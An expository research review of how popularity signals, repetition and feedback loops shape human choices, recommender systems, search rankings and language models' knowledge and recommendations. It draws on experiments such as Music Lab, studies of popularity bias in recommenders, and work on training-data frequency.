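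| What people saw | Earlier choices for the promoted option | Next choices for it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else giving a plainly wrong answer about the length of a line | 100% | 37% |
| All but one giving the wrong answer | 87.5% | 9% |
| One of two identical wines with better ratings | 100% | 66% |
| A petition with over a million signatures, against one with under 100 | 99% | 52% |
| A crowdfunding project with four donations, against one with one | 80% | 66% |

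These figures mostly measure one step in a process, so van de Rijt also ran a longer experiment. He recruited 5,068 people online and asked them to choose between two options, such as wallpapers, songs or ideas for helping the environment, in each of seven contests. Among people who saw no counts, 31% to 41% chose the less popular option. He showed another group invented counts that gave this option about 93% of earlier choices. The first hundred people who saw these counts split roughly evenly. By the end, the option preferred without counts had a majority in all seven contests.

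Song rankings in the original Music Lab worlds also corrected over time, but not completely. Van de Rijt compared each world's ranking with the independent group's. In the random grid, the average correlation rose from about 0.63 in the first half of downloads to 0.78 in the second, almost the 0.79 expected if people had seen no counts. In the sorted list, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, against an expected 0.75, and in one world it fell. The inequality of downloads levelled off but did not disappear. A chart can therefore put songs in roughly the right order and still give the top ones far more of the audience than they would get if people chose independently.

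An extra version of van de Rijt's experiment did make some false leads permanent. In it, people could choose only between options that two randomly selected earlier participants had picked. If both had picked the same option, the newcomer got it automatically. The worse option kept its lead in two of the seven contests, because fewer and fewer people had the chance to choose the better one. Someone who asks a language model for an app and gets three names is in a somewhat similar position, although they can still look elsewhere.

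### Counting one source several times

People gave other people's judgments too little weight in the urn games, but correlation neglect can lead them to give too much. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) paid people to estimate an unknown number using independent, noisy measurements from four computers. One group saw all four measurements. Another saw the first computer's measurement and three reports, each averaging that measurement with a different computer's.

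Suppose the first computer produces 12 and the other three produce 4 each. The best simple estimate is the average, 6. The second group sees 12, 8, 8 and 8. They can recover the hidden measurements, because a report of 8 that averages 12 with another number must have used a 4. But if they just average the four reports, they get 9, because the first computer influenced all of them.

Many participants made roughly this mistake, while others corrected for the overlap almost perfectly. Most knew enough arithmetic to get it right. When the researchers drew participants' attention to the overlap and the underlying measurements, their estimates improved considerably, which suggests that the main difficulty was noticing the problem.

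In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil had people read several articles that agreed on a question, such as whether Japan's economy would improve, and one that disagreed. The agreeing articles cited either different primary sources or all the same one. Across four experiments, people were about equally confident in both cases, even right after saying that agreement among independent sources was more believable.

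Readers may have failed to discount copies because they doubted that the "different" sources were independent, since several economists can rely on the same government statistics. When Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) made the independence explicit in *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus*, people trusted the independent sources more than the repeated one.

### Hearing a claim again

Repeating a claim can make people more likely to believe it, even when the repetition doesn't suggest that anyone else agrees. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked students to rate 60 plausible statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart, on a seven-point scale from false to true. Twenty of the statements appeared in every session. Their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and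 then 4.7, while the ratings of new statements stayed about the same. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, found that repetition made statements seem truer even when they contradicted facts the participants knew. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times and found that the second exposure raised perceived truth the most, with smaller and smaller gains after that. Most of this research uses trivia that people have little reason to check, so it is weaker evidence of how repetition affects someone who is about to spend money on an app.

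### Separating popularity from quality

A bestseller list can't show how much of a book's success came from its being on the list. Salganik and Watts use the example of Harry Potter, which eight publishers rejected. A fan can always say that the publishers misjudged what readers wanted and that the book would have succeeded anyway. To settle the argument, someone would have to rerun history several times from the day of publication.

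The Music Lab tested the effect of popularity on a small scale by giving the same songs eight separate histories. The voting experiments instead gave fake up-votes to randomly chosen comments. Because the choice was random, those comments were on average as good as the others, so quality can't explain their higher scores, and the researchers never had to measure it. For questions about note-taking apps, where quality is hard to measure and popular products are often better, this is a large advantage over comparing recommendations with sales or mentions.

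## Feedback loops in recommender systems and search rankings

The sorted list in the Music Lab was a very simple recommender system, because each visitor's downloads changed the ranking that later visitors saw. Shops, streaming services and search engines use more elaborate software, but they also rank items partly by what people bought, played or linked to before. People choose largely from the items near the top, and their choices become the data for the next ranking.

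Whether the loop makes popular items more popular depends on how strongly the ranking favours items that are already ahead and how many people follow the ranking.

### A small model of the loop

Suppose three apps, A, B and C, have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of users' attention. A system recommends an app with share *s* in proportion to *s*ᵅ, so a larger α favours the leader more. A fraction λ of new attention follows the recommendations, and the rest goes to the apps in the same proportions as before. In the next round:

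new share = (1 − λ)*s* + λ*s*ᵅ / (sum of *s*ᵅ over all the apps)

With α = 2, the system squares the shares, which gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. These add up to 0.38, so A gets 0.25/0.38, or 66%, of the recommendations. If λ = 0.3, A's new share is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.66, or about 0.55. B falls to 0.28 and C to 0.17. Each further round widens A's lead, and after ten rounds A has 96% of the attention, although none of the apps has changed.

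With α = 1, the recommendations match the existing shares, so the shares stay the same, and an app that got its lead by luck keeps it. With α below 1, small apps get more than their share of the recommendations, and the three shares gradually become equal even if A is the best app.

A system that always names only the leader is the extreme case of a large α. It raises A's share from 0.5 to 0.65 in one round. All its recommendations would go to A however small A's lead was, even if the shares were 34%, 33% and 33%.

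The long-run result also depends on how people who ignore the recommendations choose. So far, we have assumed that their choices match the current shares. In the last column of the table, we assume instead that they follow their own fixed tastes and always split 50/30/20.

| Recommendations (λ = 0.3) | A, B and C after one round | A after ten rounds, if others copy current shares | A after ten rounds, if others have fixed tastes |
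|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 0.47, 0.31, 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| α = 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| α = 2 | 0.55, 0.28, 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| Leader only | 0.65, 0.21, 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.65 |

Fixed tastes limit the loop. If 70% of attention doesn't depend on popularity, C keeps at least 70% of its original share, however low the system ranks it.

Fleder and Hosanagar (2008), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, worked out the single-answer case with fixed tastes for a shop that sells two products, white and black, and always recommends whichever has sold more. If 90% of customers would choose white unaided and a quarter of them accept the recommendation, white's share of sales rises modestly to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25, or about 93%. But if only 55% would choose white and three quarters accept the recommendation, white ends up with either 89% or 14% of sales, depending on which product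 gets ahead early.

Their formula also shows how a measure of concentration can mislead. Suppose 70% of customers would choose white on their own, 30% accept the shop's recommendation, and black takes the lead. White then settles at 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of sales and never catches up. Sales are far more even than 70/30, but only because the shop keeps recommending the product that fewer customers wanted.

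### Simulations with many users

The two-product shop is too simple to be much of a guide to Netflix or Amazon, which use *collaborative filtering*, meaning they recommend what people with similar histories chose. Researchers can seldom experiment on such companies' systems, so much of the evidence comes from simulated users.

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started with about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users of the website MovieLens. In each of 20 rounds, an algorithm recommended films, simulated users picked some, and the researchers added these picks to the data before retraining the algorithm. They tried three algorithms, one of which recommended the most popular films a user hadn't seen. With all three, the average popularity of the recommended films rose over the rounds, and the recommendations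 covered less of the catalogue.

Mansoury and colleagues also give a short mathematical argument. If the data contain *N* ratings and *K* new ones go to films whose average popularity is higher by θ, the average popularity in the data rises by *K*θ/(*N* + *K*). The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that θ is positive, meaning that the system already recommends films more popular than those in its data. The argument therefore can't show that recommenders in general do so.

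The simulation's assumptions also make a strong loop likely. Every new rating comes from a recommendation, which corresponds to λ = 1, and users pick films by their position in the list, regardless of whether they would like them. Real viewers would sometimes turn down a recommended film or find one elsewhere.

Women had supplied about a quarter of the ratings. Over the 20 rounds, the mix of genres changed more in their profiles than in men's, and it moved towards the average of all users, which mostly reflected men's ratings. The women's actual tastes may not have changed, but the system's record of them became less accurate.

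Researchers can tell whether users are worse off only if they know what those users would have enjoyed. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users and specified how much each would enjoy every item. They could then compare several recommenders with an ideal one that was given these values.

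People with similar tastes should often choose the same things, so some agreement between users is desirable. Chaney and colleagues therefore measured how far each user's choices overlapped with those of the most similar user, and compared this with the overlap under ideal recommendations. When they trained the recommenders only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal and then returned to it. When they retrained at every step on choices that earlier recommendations had influenced, the overlap kept growing, but users didn't get more enjoyment from their choices. This happened with every recommender except one that recommended items at random. Users whose choices had become most like those of similar users also tended to get the least enjoyment.

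However, greater similarity among users didn't always come with greater concentration of attention on popular items. Matrix factorisation (a common form of collaborative filtering) made users about as alike as a recommender that matched items to users by the items' described features, but it distributed attention across items more unequally.

### One person's variety and everybody's

People often say that recommendations helped them discover something new, and they can be right even if total sales become more concentrated. For example, four readers might each read two books a year by a favourite author, with no two readers sharing a favourite. A recommender then persuades all four to replace one of their books with the same bestseller by a fifth author. Each reader now reads two authors instead of one, but the fifth author gets half of all the reading, whereas previously each favourite got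 a quarter.

Fleder and Hosanagar proposed that recommenders can raise individual diversity while lowering collective diversity. They added that the effect depends on what the recommender replaces. If people previously relied on bestseller lists, which favour popular products even more, a recommender can spread sales more widely.

Studies of real users have found conflicting effects on both individual and overall diversity. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* cites work by Lee and Hosanagar (2018) in which recommendations broadened individual choices but concentrated total demand. It also cites 2020 studies by Anderson and colleagues and by Holtz and colleagues that connect recommendations with less varied listening. In the Netflix experiment, better recommendations moved attention away from the biggest titles.

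The simulations in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* suggest one reason for the conflict over individual diversity. They started from real Amazon and Last.fm records, covered two years of shopping and listening, and varied the fraction of choices that followed recommendations from none to all. By the end, simulated Last.fm users who followed more recommendations had more varied listening, yet every group's listening had become less varied. A researcher who compares users at a single moment could therefore conclude that recommendations broaden people's choices, while one who follows the same users for two years would see their choices narrow.

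That narrowing also happened when nobody followed the recommendations, so they can't explain all of it. The simulation assumed that when users chose for themselves, 80% of the options they considered were either their own past favourites or items popular with everybody. This assumption probably explains much of the narrowing.

The effect on collective diversity depended greatly on the algorithm and the market. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient of Amazon purchases was 0.71 if nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 if everybody always did. As the fraction following them rose from 20% to 80%, purchases of coffee, the most popular item, increased by 36%, while purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86%. A recommender that suggested items similar to a user's earlier choices sent more attention to obscure items. On Last.fm, total concentration changed much less. In both markets, the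 growth in concentration slowed over time, as it does in the small model when some people keep to their own tastes.

### Do search engines entrench popular pages?

Researchers debated a similar question about search engines two decades ago. Google's early ranking relied heavily on *PageRank*, which scores a page by how many other pages link to it and how important those pages are. If people find pages through Google and then link to them, well-linked pages should gain still more links.

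Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart. The 20% of pages with the most links at the start received more than 70% of the new links, while the bottom 60% received virtually none.

This shows that popular pages gain more links, but not that search engines are responsible, since people who browse by following links also find well-linked pages more easily. Relative to the links they already had, pages between the 60th and 80th percentiles grew faster than the top fifth, so the result also doesn't show that the most popular pages were pulling away from the rest.

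Cho and Roy therefore turned to theory. They compared a world where people only follow links with one where they find everything through a single search engine. In the world without search, visits to a page are proportional to its popularity. For the world with search, they combined two empirical patterns:

- The chance that someone clicks on a result falls with its rank, in proportion to rank to the power −3/2.
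- A page's rank falls as its PageRank rises, in proportion to PageRank to the power −3/2.

Combining the two relations makes visits proportional to popularity to the power 9/4. In the small model this corresponds to α = 2.25, compared with α = 1 for browsing. A page that 90% of people like gets 9 times as many visits as one that 10% like if people browse, and 140 times as many if they search.

A new page takes much longer to become popular in the search world than in the browsing world. Cho and Roy considered an excellent page that everyone who sees it will like, but that only one person in 100 million likes at the start. It becomes popular within about 25 units of time in the browsing world and after 1,650 in the search world, which is 66 times as long. Once the page gets noticed, its popularity rises almost at once, so a search engine might only have to promote it briefly. *Shuffling a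 Stacked Deck* proposed a similar approach, putting part of the ranking in random order so that new pages get a chance. Some modern recommenders also show people some items at random to learn how good they are, which can break the feedback loop, according to *Recommender Systems* (2023).

Two years later, Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues (2006), in *The egalitarian effect of search engines*, compared the theory with traffic to 28,164 websites. They had also expected search to favour popular sites, and had estimated that traffic would grow as the number of links raised to the power of about 1.8. But traffic grew more slowly than the number of links. Popular sites got less traffic than either Cho and Roy's model of search or the browsing model predicted.

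Fortunato and colleagues explained this by the variety of things people search for, whereas Cho and Roy had assumed that the search engine always returns the same pages in the same order. Most queries match only a small part of the web. A page with few links may come first for someone who wants a note-taking app that handles chemical formulas offline, because the famous pages don't mention those features. When Fortunato and colleagues simulated 4.5 million queries with a realistic mix of broad and narrow ones, the results closely matched the traffic data.

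That is a good explanation, but the data cover visits from every source, not just search, so some of the traffic to obscure sites may have come from bookmarks or emails. Cho and Roy's model may still be roughly right for a broad query such as "best note-taking app", where everyone competes for the same few places at the top.

In *Quantifying Biases in Online Information Exposure*, Nikolov, Lalmas and colleagues (2018) could separate traffic by source, using nearly 2.4 billion clicks that users of a Yahoo browser toolbar made in 2014 and 2015. Traffic was proportional to PageRank, so it was more concentrated than Fortunato and colleagues had found, but there was still no sign that it grew faster than PageRank (an exponent above 1). Search favoured popular sites less than email, social media, Wikipedia or Google News did, but all five favoured them more than a simulated random walk through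 the web did.

Visits to news sites were much more concentrated on popular outlets, and the differences between platforms were small. It's hard to know what people would have done without search, since they use search and email for different purposes. But neither set of traffic data supports the prediction that search engines would make the web much more unequal than browsing does. The variety of queries seems to have been an important reason, so obscure items may be less protected when many people ask the same broad question.

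### Language models as recommenders

A language model can recommend films without records of what other people watched. The user lists some films, and the model suggests others based on what it learned from its training text. Famous films appear in that text more often, so one might expect a language model to favour them more than collaborative filtering does.

*Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel, 2024) measures popularity bias in language models' film recommendations, using MovieLens data. The researchers gave users' viewing histories to four language models and asked for ten films each user hadn't seen. They took the logarithm of the number of ratings each film had received, averaged it over the recommended films, and subtracted the average for the films the user had already watched. A score of zero means the recommendations are about as popular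 as the user's own choices. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.38 means a typical recommended film had about 1.5 times as many ratings as a typical film in the user's history, and 0.96 means about 2.6 times as many.

The last column of the table shows the proportion of users whose ten recommendations included at least one film that they had watched but the researchers had held back.

| Recommender | Popularity bias | Users with a correct recommendation |
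|---|---|---|
| Most popular films | 1.46 | 1.4% |
| Collaborative filtering by similar films | 0.96 | 28.2% |
| Collaborative filtering by similar users | 0.63 | 41.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 6.7% |
| Claude v1 | 0.57 | 5.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 8.1% |
| Claude v2.1 | 0.38 | 5.4% |
| Random films | −4.02 | 0.1% |

Three of the four language models had less popularity bias than either form of collaborative filtering, but all four still recommended films that were more popular than the ones users had chosen before. The score for random films shows that those earlier choices were already very popular for the catalogue, so even recommendations that scored zero would mostly sustain the popularity of famous films.

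Collaborative filtering was far more accurate, but the comparison favours it. It used everyone's ratings, while the language models were given only one user's history. And as Chaney and colleagues point out, MovieLens itself recommends films by collaborative filtering, so its records probably include many films that people watched because a similar algorithm suggested them.

The language models' weakness may also reflect what they learn from text. In *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation*, Hu (2025) tested dozens of models on film and shopping data. Their first choice was right 55% of the time when they had to pick similar items from a list, but only 13% of the time when they had to match users with items by patterns that a neural network had learned from people's behaviour.

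Lichtenberg and colleagues also tried to reduce popularity bias by changing the instructions. When they asked the models to match the popularity of the films each user had watched, Claude v2.1's bias score fell from 0.38 to 0.18 and its accuracy from 5.4% to 4.4%, while GPT-4's score barely changed. Asking for niche films and no mainstream blockbusters had a much stronger effect, moving GPT-4's score from 0.39 to −0.97, but its accuracy fell from 8.1% to 0.5%. That drop may be overstated, because some good niche recommendations weren't in the MovieLens catalogue and couldn't count as correct.

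All four models are now several generations old. An average popularity score also doesn't measure concentration, since a model could score low while recommending the same ten moderately popular films to everyone.

Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs*. They counted how many niche films, those outside the most popular fifth, a model recommended to at least one user. Given a plain request for ten films or TV shows, Alibaba's Qwen-max covered only 1.3% of the niche films. It covered 70% of the niche books, so the result depends heavily on the catalogue.

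Luo and colleagues report that models asked for a "diverse" list mostly replaced one popular film with another from a different genre. Their figures are more mixed. The request raised Qwen-max's coverage of niche films to about 5% but lowered a small Llama model's from 3.6% to between 2% and 3%, so it did little to make the lists reliably broader.

They got better results by telling the model which items were popular and whether the user preferred popular or niche ones. Qwen-max's coverage of niche films rose to 6.2%, and its accuracy score, which would be 1 if the first recommendation always suited the user, rose from 0.08 to 0.45. This seems to contradict the trade-off that Lichtenberg and colleagues found. However, the rule used for those figures classed only nine of the 138,493 MovieLens users as preferring niche films, so identifying niche users can hardly explain the improvement. The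 plain request may have been a poor starting point. In the book data, which contained thousands of niche readers, the same method raised Qwen-max's coverage from 70% to 82% but its accuracy score only from 0.026 to 0.035.

Luo and colleagues say that language models amplify popularity bias, but they didn't compare the models with collaborative filtering, so their results don't overturn the earlier comparison. Neither team fed users' choices back into the system to see what happens over time. A film service can retrain its recommender on last month's clicks, but the effects of a general-purpose language model's recommendations would reach it more slowly, through what people later wrote about the films. A language model trained directly on clicks, like Ishihara's news model, is closer to an ordinary recommender.

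## How mention frequency in training data shapes what models know and prefer

A general-purpose language model learns mostly from text rather than clicks. How often that text mentions things could affect the model's answers about an obscure app, such as J in the example of ten note-taking apps, in three ways:

- The model may not *know* J, so it can't say what J does even when someone asks.
- It may know J but not *name* it when someone asks for a good note-taking app.
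- It may *rate* J below a more famous app when someone asks it to compare the two.

A model might describe J accurately but never suggest it, or never suggest J but prefer it in a direct comparison. Most of the research is about what models know, and much less is about how they rate things.

### What next-word training rewards

Suppose the training text contains many sentences that begin "The best note-taking app is". A comes next in 60% of them, B in 25% and C in 15%. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Its average penalty on these sentences is therefore:

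−[0.60 ln *p*(A) + 0.25 ln *p*(B) + 0.15 ln *p*(C)]

The penalty is lowest, at about 0.94, when the three probabilities are 60%, 25% and 15%. Even if C is the best app, giving it 90% and the others 5% each raises the penalty to 2.56, so training pushes the model back towards A.

At this stage, the model learns what people write. It can still make good judgments, because the text also contains test results, complaints and reasons. But a high probability for A after those words isn't in itself a judgment that A is better.

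### Rare facts in older and newer models

Early research found that models knew little about things that rarely appear in their training text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

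To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers deleted those relevant to a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model from scratch. It did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. But a subject's fame alone wasn't enough. When very few documents mentioned both the subject and the answer (Dante and Florence, for a question about where Dante was born), the number that mentioned just one of them no longer predicted accuracy.

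*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) measured popularity by Wikipedia page views instead. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right, and GPT-3, the strongest model tested, got only 19% right. A much smaller model that was given one retrieved Wikipedia passage beat GPT-3 on these questions.

The best models now store far more facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply its last part when shown the original passage up to that point. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. To count as recalling a fact, a model had to answer four questions about it correctly without seeing the passage. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

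| | Facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages | Facts from the most-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled without reasoning first (share of stored facts) | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Recalled with reasoning first (share of stored facts) | about 83% | about 96% |

Popularity has little effect on what this model has stored but a larger effect on what it can recall. Reasoning before answering roughly halves the gap in recall.

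The direction of a question also affects how easily models answer it. If a passage says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, models can name the club when asked about the band more easily than they can name the band when asked about the club. When Calderon and colleagues offered several possible answers, the second kind of question was no harder than the first. A request for a recommendation resembles the second kind. A web page about J might say that it handles chemical formulas, but the user starts from chemical formulas and needs the name J. A model could easily recognise J as suitable without suggesting it.

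Models may not know even facts from ordinary Wikipedia pages, which aren't especially obscure. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in both Arabic and English. A fact counted as unknown if fewer than a quarter of a model's answers about it were right. Depending on the model and language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown. Even among the most popular tenth of facts, at least 58% were unknown in every case.

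Aijaz and colleagues argue that the models really lack these facts, because for at least 91% of the unknown ones, none of eight attempts produced the right answer. But they only asked questions, and some of the facts might have emerged if the models had seen the original passage, as in Calderon and colleagues' test. The largest closed models, which weren't in the study, probably also know more.

A model's size seems to affect how many facts it knows more than its release date does. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked open models 1,400 questions of varying obscurity and found no clear improvement in newer models over older ones of the same size. The estimated gain was 0.13 percentage points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. Li's explanation is that a model can work out the answer to a reasoning problem but has to store an arbitrary fact, such as the year a museum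 opened. Because its capacity is limited, it stores the facts that appear most often in its training data.

A model that can look things up needs to store less. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports that models with access to tools score almost perfectly on the benchmark's short factual questions. But retrieval can also favour well-known things. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that search systems that match texts by meaning often miss obscure people and places. It cites earlier work in which such systems did far worse than simple keyword matching on questions about obscure subjects.

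What a model learned in training can also affect which sites it visits. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial research, 26.7% of the web pages that Claude Fable 5 tried to read were on sites that hadn't appeared in its earlier searches, compared with less than 5% for most of the other models. It went directly to familiar sites, such as the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's. Going directly to an official source is often sensible, but little-known sites can't gain visits this way.

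### Repeating a false claim

Models need repetition to learn facts, but it can also teach them falsehoods. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 well-established facts. Some statements were correct and others were plausible but wrong, such as that hockey players hit a "ball" instead of a puck. The researchers wrote each claim in many styles, including news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia entries, and varied the share that were false.

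When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% false, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives the "over 55%" figure for the whole range from 50% upwards, which doesn't match its detailed results.) Roughly a quarter to a third of answers matched neither the true nor the false version.

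This is good causal evidence that repetition during training can change which of two claims a model prefers. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the models gave the false answer only about 30% of the time, so they weren't simply taking a majority vote. Their earlier training presumably favoured the true answers, but it did not prevent their preferences from shifting more on common, concrete facts than on specialised ones.

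The models were small, and their extra training used only statements about these facts, so it was far more concentrated than an ordinary update from the web. True statements became rarer as false ones became more common, so the experiment measures the effect of a claim's *share* of the text. It can't show whether a thousand copies of one article have as much effect as a thousand separate reports.

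### Which mentions count

In one large study, the amount of text about a person was a poor predictor of how often models named them, which suggests that mentions alone don't determine which items a model names. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked 11 models in 12 languages who was responsible for 21 disputed inventions and discoveries, such as the radio and the telephone, and collected 75,896 answers. The size of a claimant's Wikipedia article in the language of the question correlated at only 0.20 with how often the answers named that person.

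Article size is a crude measure of how often people write about someone, since a long article is still one document. Many famous claimants were also already named in nearly every answer, so longer articles could hardly raise their figures. The answers named Newton, Bell and the Wright brothers 98% to 100% of the time in every language. The researchers' ratings of how far each claimant dominates the written record of the dispute were a better predictor. These ratings had a moderate correlation of 0.47 with being named when the question mentioned the claimant, but they depend on the researchers' judgment.

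In the same study, the models named Alexander Popov, whom Russians celebrate as the inventor of radio, in 85% of answers to questions in Russian but only 48% of answers in other languages. The models had evidently learned about Popov, but whether they mentioned him depended partly on the language of the question.

How often something is mentioned in text can also differ from how many people use it. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 36 models on 4,685 people, tools, companies and other things. They counted a model as recognising something only if it gave a correct, specific fact that couldn't be guessed from the question. The website tuixue.online, which tracked available appointments for US visas, had nearly a million users at its peak, but only 39% of the models recognised it. More of them recognised nanoGPT, a programming project with a far smaller audience.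 Li and Shi suggest that people told each other what the visa site did without writing its name in places that reach training data.

A language model could therefore have almost no information about an app with many satisfied users and overstate the importance of one that programmers discuss at length. Even among news events, peak public interest predicted recognition better than how long the interest lasted. Li and Shi's explanation is that most articles about an event appear when interest peaks.

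### Do models score common things as better?

After next-word training, most companies train their models further so that people like the answers more. In a common method, people choose the answer they prefer from each of many pairs. A second model, called a *reward model*, learns to predict these choices and gives each answer a score. The company then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores. If reward models gave common words higher scores because they were common, this stage would add to any advantage those words had from the training text.

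Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for such an effect in ten open reward models. They had each model score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to a question asking for the greatest thing ever, then did the same for the best and worst things. They checked whether words that are common in English got higher scores. Because positive words tend to be common, the researchers also repeated the analysis controlling for how positive or negative each word is.

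| Question | Models that scored common words higher | After controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

For the "best" question, most of the apparent preference for common words seems to arise because they are more positive. The effect on the "worst" question is more puzzling because it remained after the control. If a reward model gives a common word a higher score as an answer to "worst", the score can't reflect a favourable rating of the thing the word names. The model may just favour common words as answers. Christian and colleagues suspect that this tendency comes from the language models that developers use to build reward models. It could also be partly reasonable, since a familiar word often makes a clearer one-word answer.

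None of this shows that reward models overrate famous products. Abdallah and colleagues came closer to testing how models rate options. In their quiz experiments, more famous wrong options lowered some models' accuracy, but the quizzes covered facts rather than quality.

### How a 30% share can become near certainty

A language model can name apps out of proportion to their probabilities. When software picks the next word, a setting called the *temperature* controls how strongly it favours the most likely words. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 100%. This is the formula from the small model of the recommender loop, with α = 1/*T*.

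Suppose a model's probabilities for the ten apps equal their shares of web mentions, so that A has 30%, B 20%, C 12% and the other seven 38% combined. At a temperature of 1, the model names A 30% of the time. At 0.5, the software squares the shares, and A's share of the total becomes 900/1,698, or 53%. At 0.2 it reaches 87%, and at 0 the model always names A.

Preference tuning can have a similar effect. In a standard version, the ideal tuned model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. A smaller β weakens the penalty for departing from the original model, which allows larger changes.

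Suppose people prefer an answer naming A to an otherwise identical answer naming another app 60% of the time, perhaps because they have heard of A. The usual formula for reward models turns this into a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If β is 0.2, tuning multiplies A's odds relative to each other app by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6.

| | A | B | C | Other seven apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning, temperature 1 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 38.0% |
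| Before tuning, temperature 0.5 | 53.0% | 23.6% | 8.5% | 15.0% |
| Before tuning, temperature 0.2 | 87.1% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| After tuning, temperature 1 | 76.5% | 6.7% | 4.0% | 12.8% |
| After tuning, temperature 0.5 | 98.5% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

A weak preference among raters and a moderately low temperature raised one app's share from 30% to 98.5%, although the model's information about the other nine has not changed. The result depends on the invented numbers. If raters had no preference between the apps, tuning would not change the shares, and if they preferred a lesser-known app, tuning would raise that app's share. But lowering the temperature always increases the share of whichever app is already ahead.

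### Why models from different companies agree

Sharpening also makes models more alike. If ten companies' models all put A slightly ahead of B, then at a low enough temperature all ten will recommend A. A user who asks several of them and gets the same name each time might take this for independent agreement.

Different language models probably have similar starting points. Kandpal and colleagues counted how many documents in each of five collections of training text supported the answers to the same quiz questions. The counts had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between collections, although different groups had assembled the collections by different methods.

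The models' knowledge is correspondingly similar. In Li and Shi's study, differences between the people and things accounted for 56% of the variation in whether a model recognised something, and differences between models for only 9%. When models from three companies had to choose which of two names they recognised better, their rankings correlated at about 0.90 with one another. But a model's ranking was almost unrelated to how well it had done on the names it knew, so the rankings seem to reflect how famous the names were.

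Compared with chance, models from different developers overlap more in the facts they know than in the facts they lack. The overlap is 5 to 12 times the expected level for known facts and 1.1 to 1.6 times for unknown ones. Aijaz and colleagues conclude instead that models share their ignorance more than their knowledge. For two models from different developers, they divided the number of facts that both lacked by the number that at least one lacked, and got between 0.75 and 0.91. The same calculation for known facts gave 0.16 to 0.61. But two models that each lacked a random 85% of the facts would already score 0.74 for shared ignorance, because they lack so many.

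Models with similar knowledge can still answer differently. The 11 models Guey and colleagues tested nearly always named the most famous claimants, but they usually named rivals too, and only 4.6% of answers presented one person's claim as settled fact. That share ranged from 0.7% for GLM-5.1 to 11.5% for Grok 4.3, partly because some models write shorter answers. The reward models also differed. One gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", while another from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. None of these studies compared the same language model before and after tuning, so they don't show how much of the agreement comes from tuning and how much from the training text.

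## Experiments with repeated documents in the prompt

A claim can also appear several times in a single prompt, for example when five search results copy the same press release. This repetition is much easier to study than repetition in training, because a researcher can change the documents and ask the model again straight away.

In these experiments, a researcher picks a question with two competing answers and gives the model documents supporting each. They then add documents on one side, keep everything else the same and measure how much the answer changes. For example, a model might read one page saying that app J works offline and another saying that it doesn't. If adding a second copy of the first page makes the model more likely to say that J works offline, that is a *repetition effect*, a change in the answer caused by showing the model the same information more than once.

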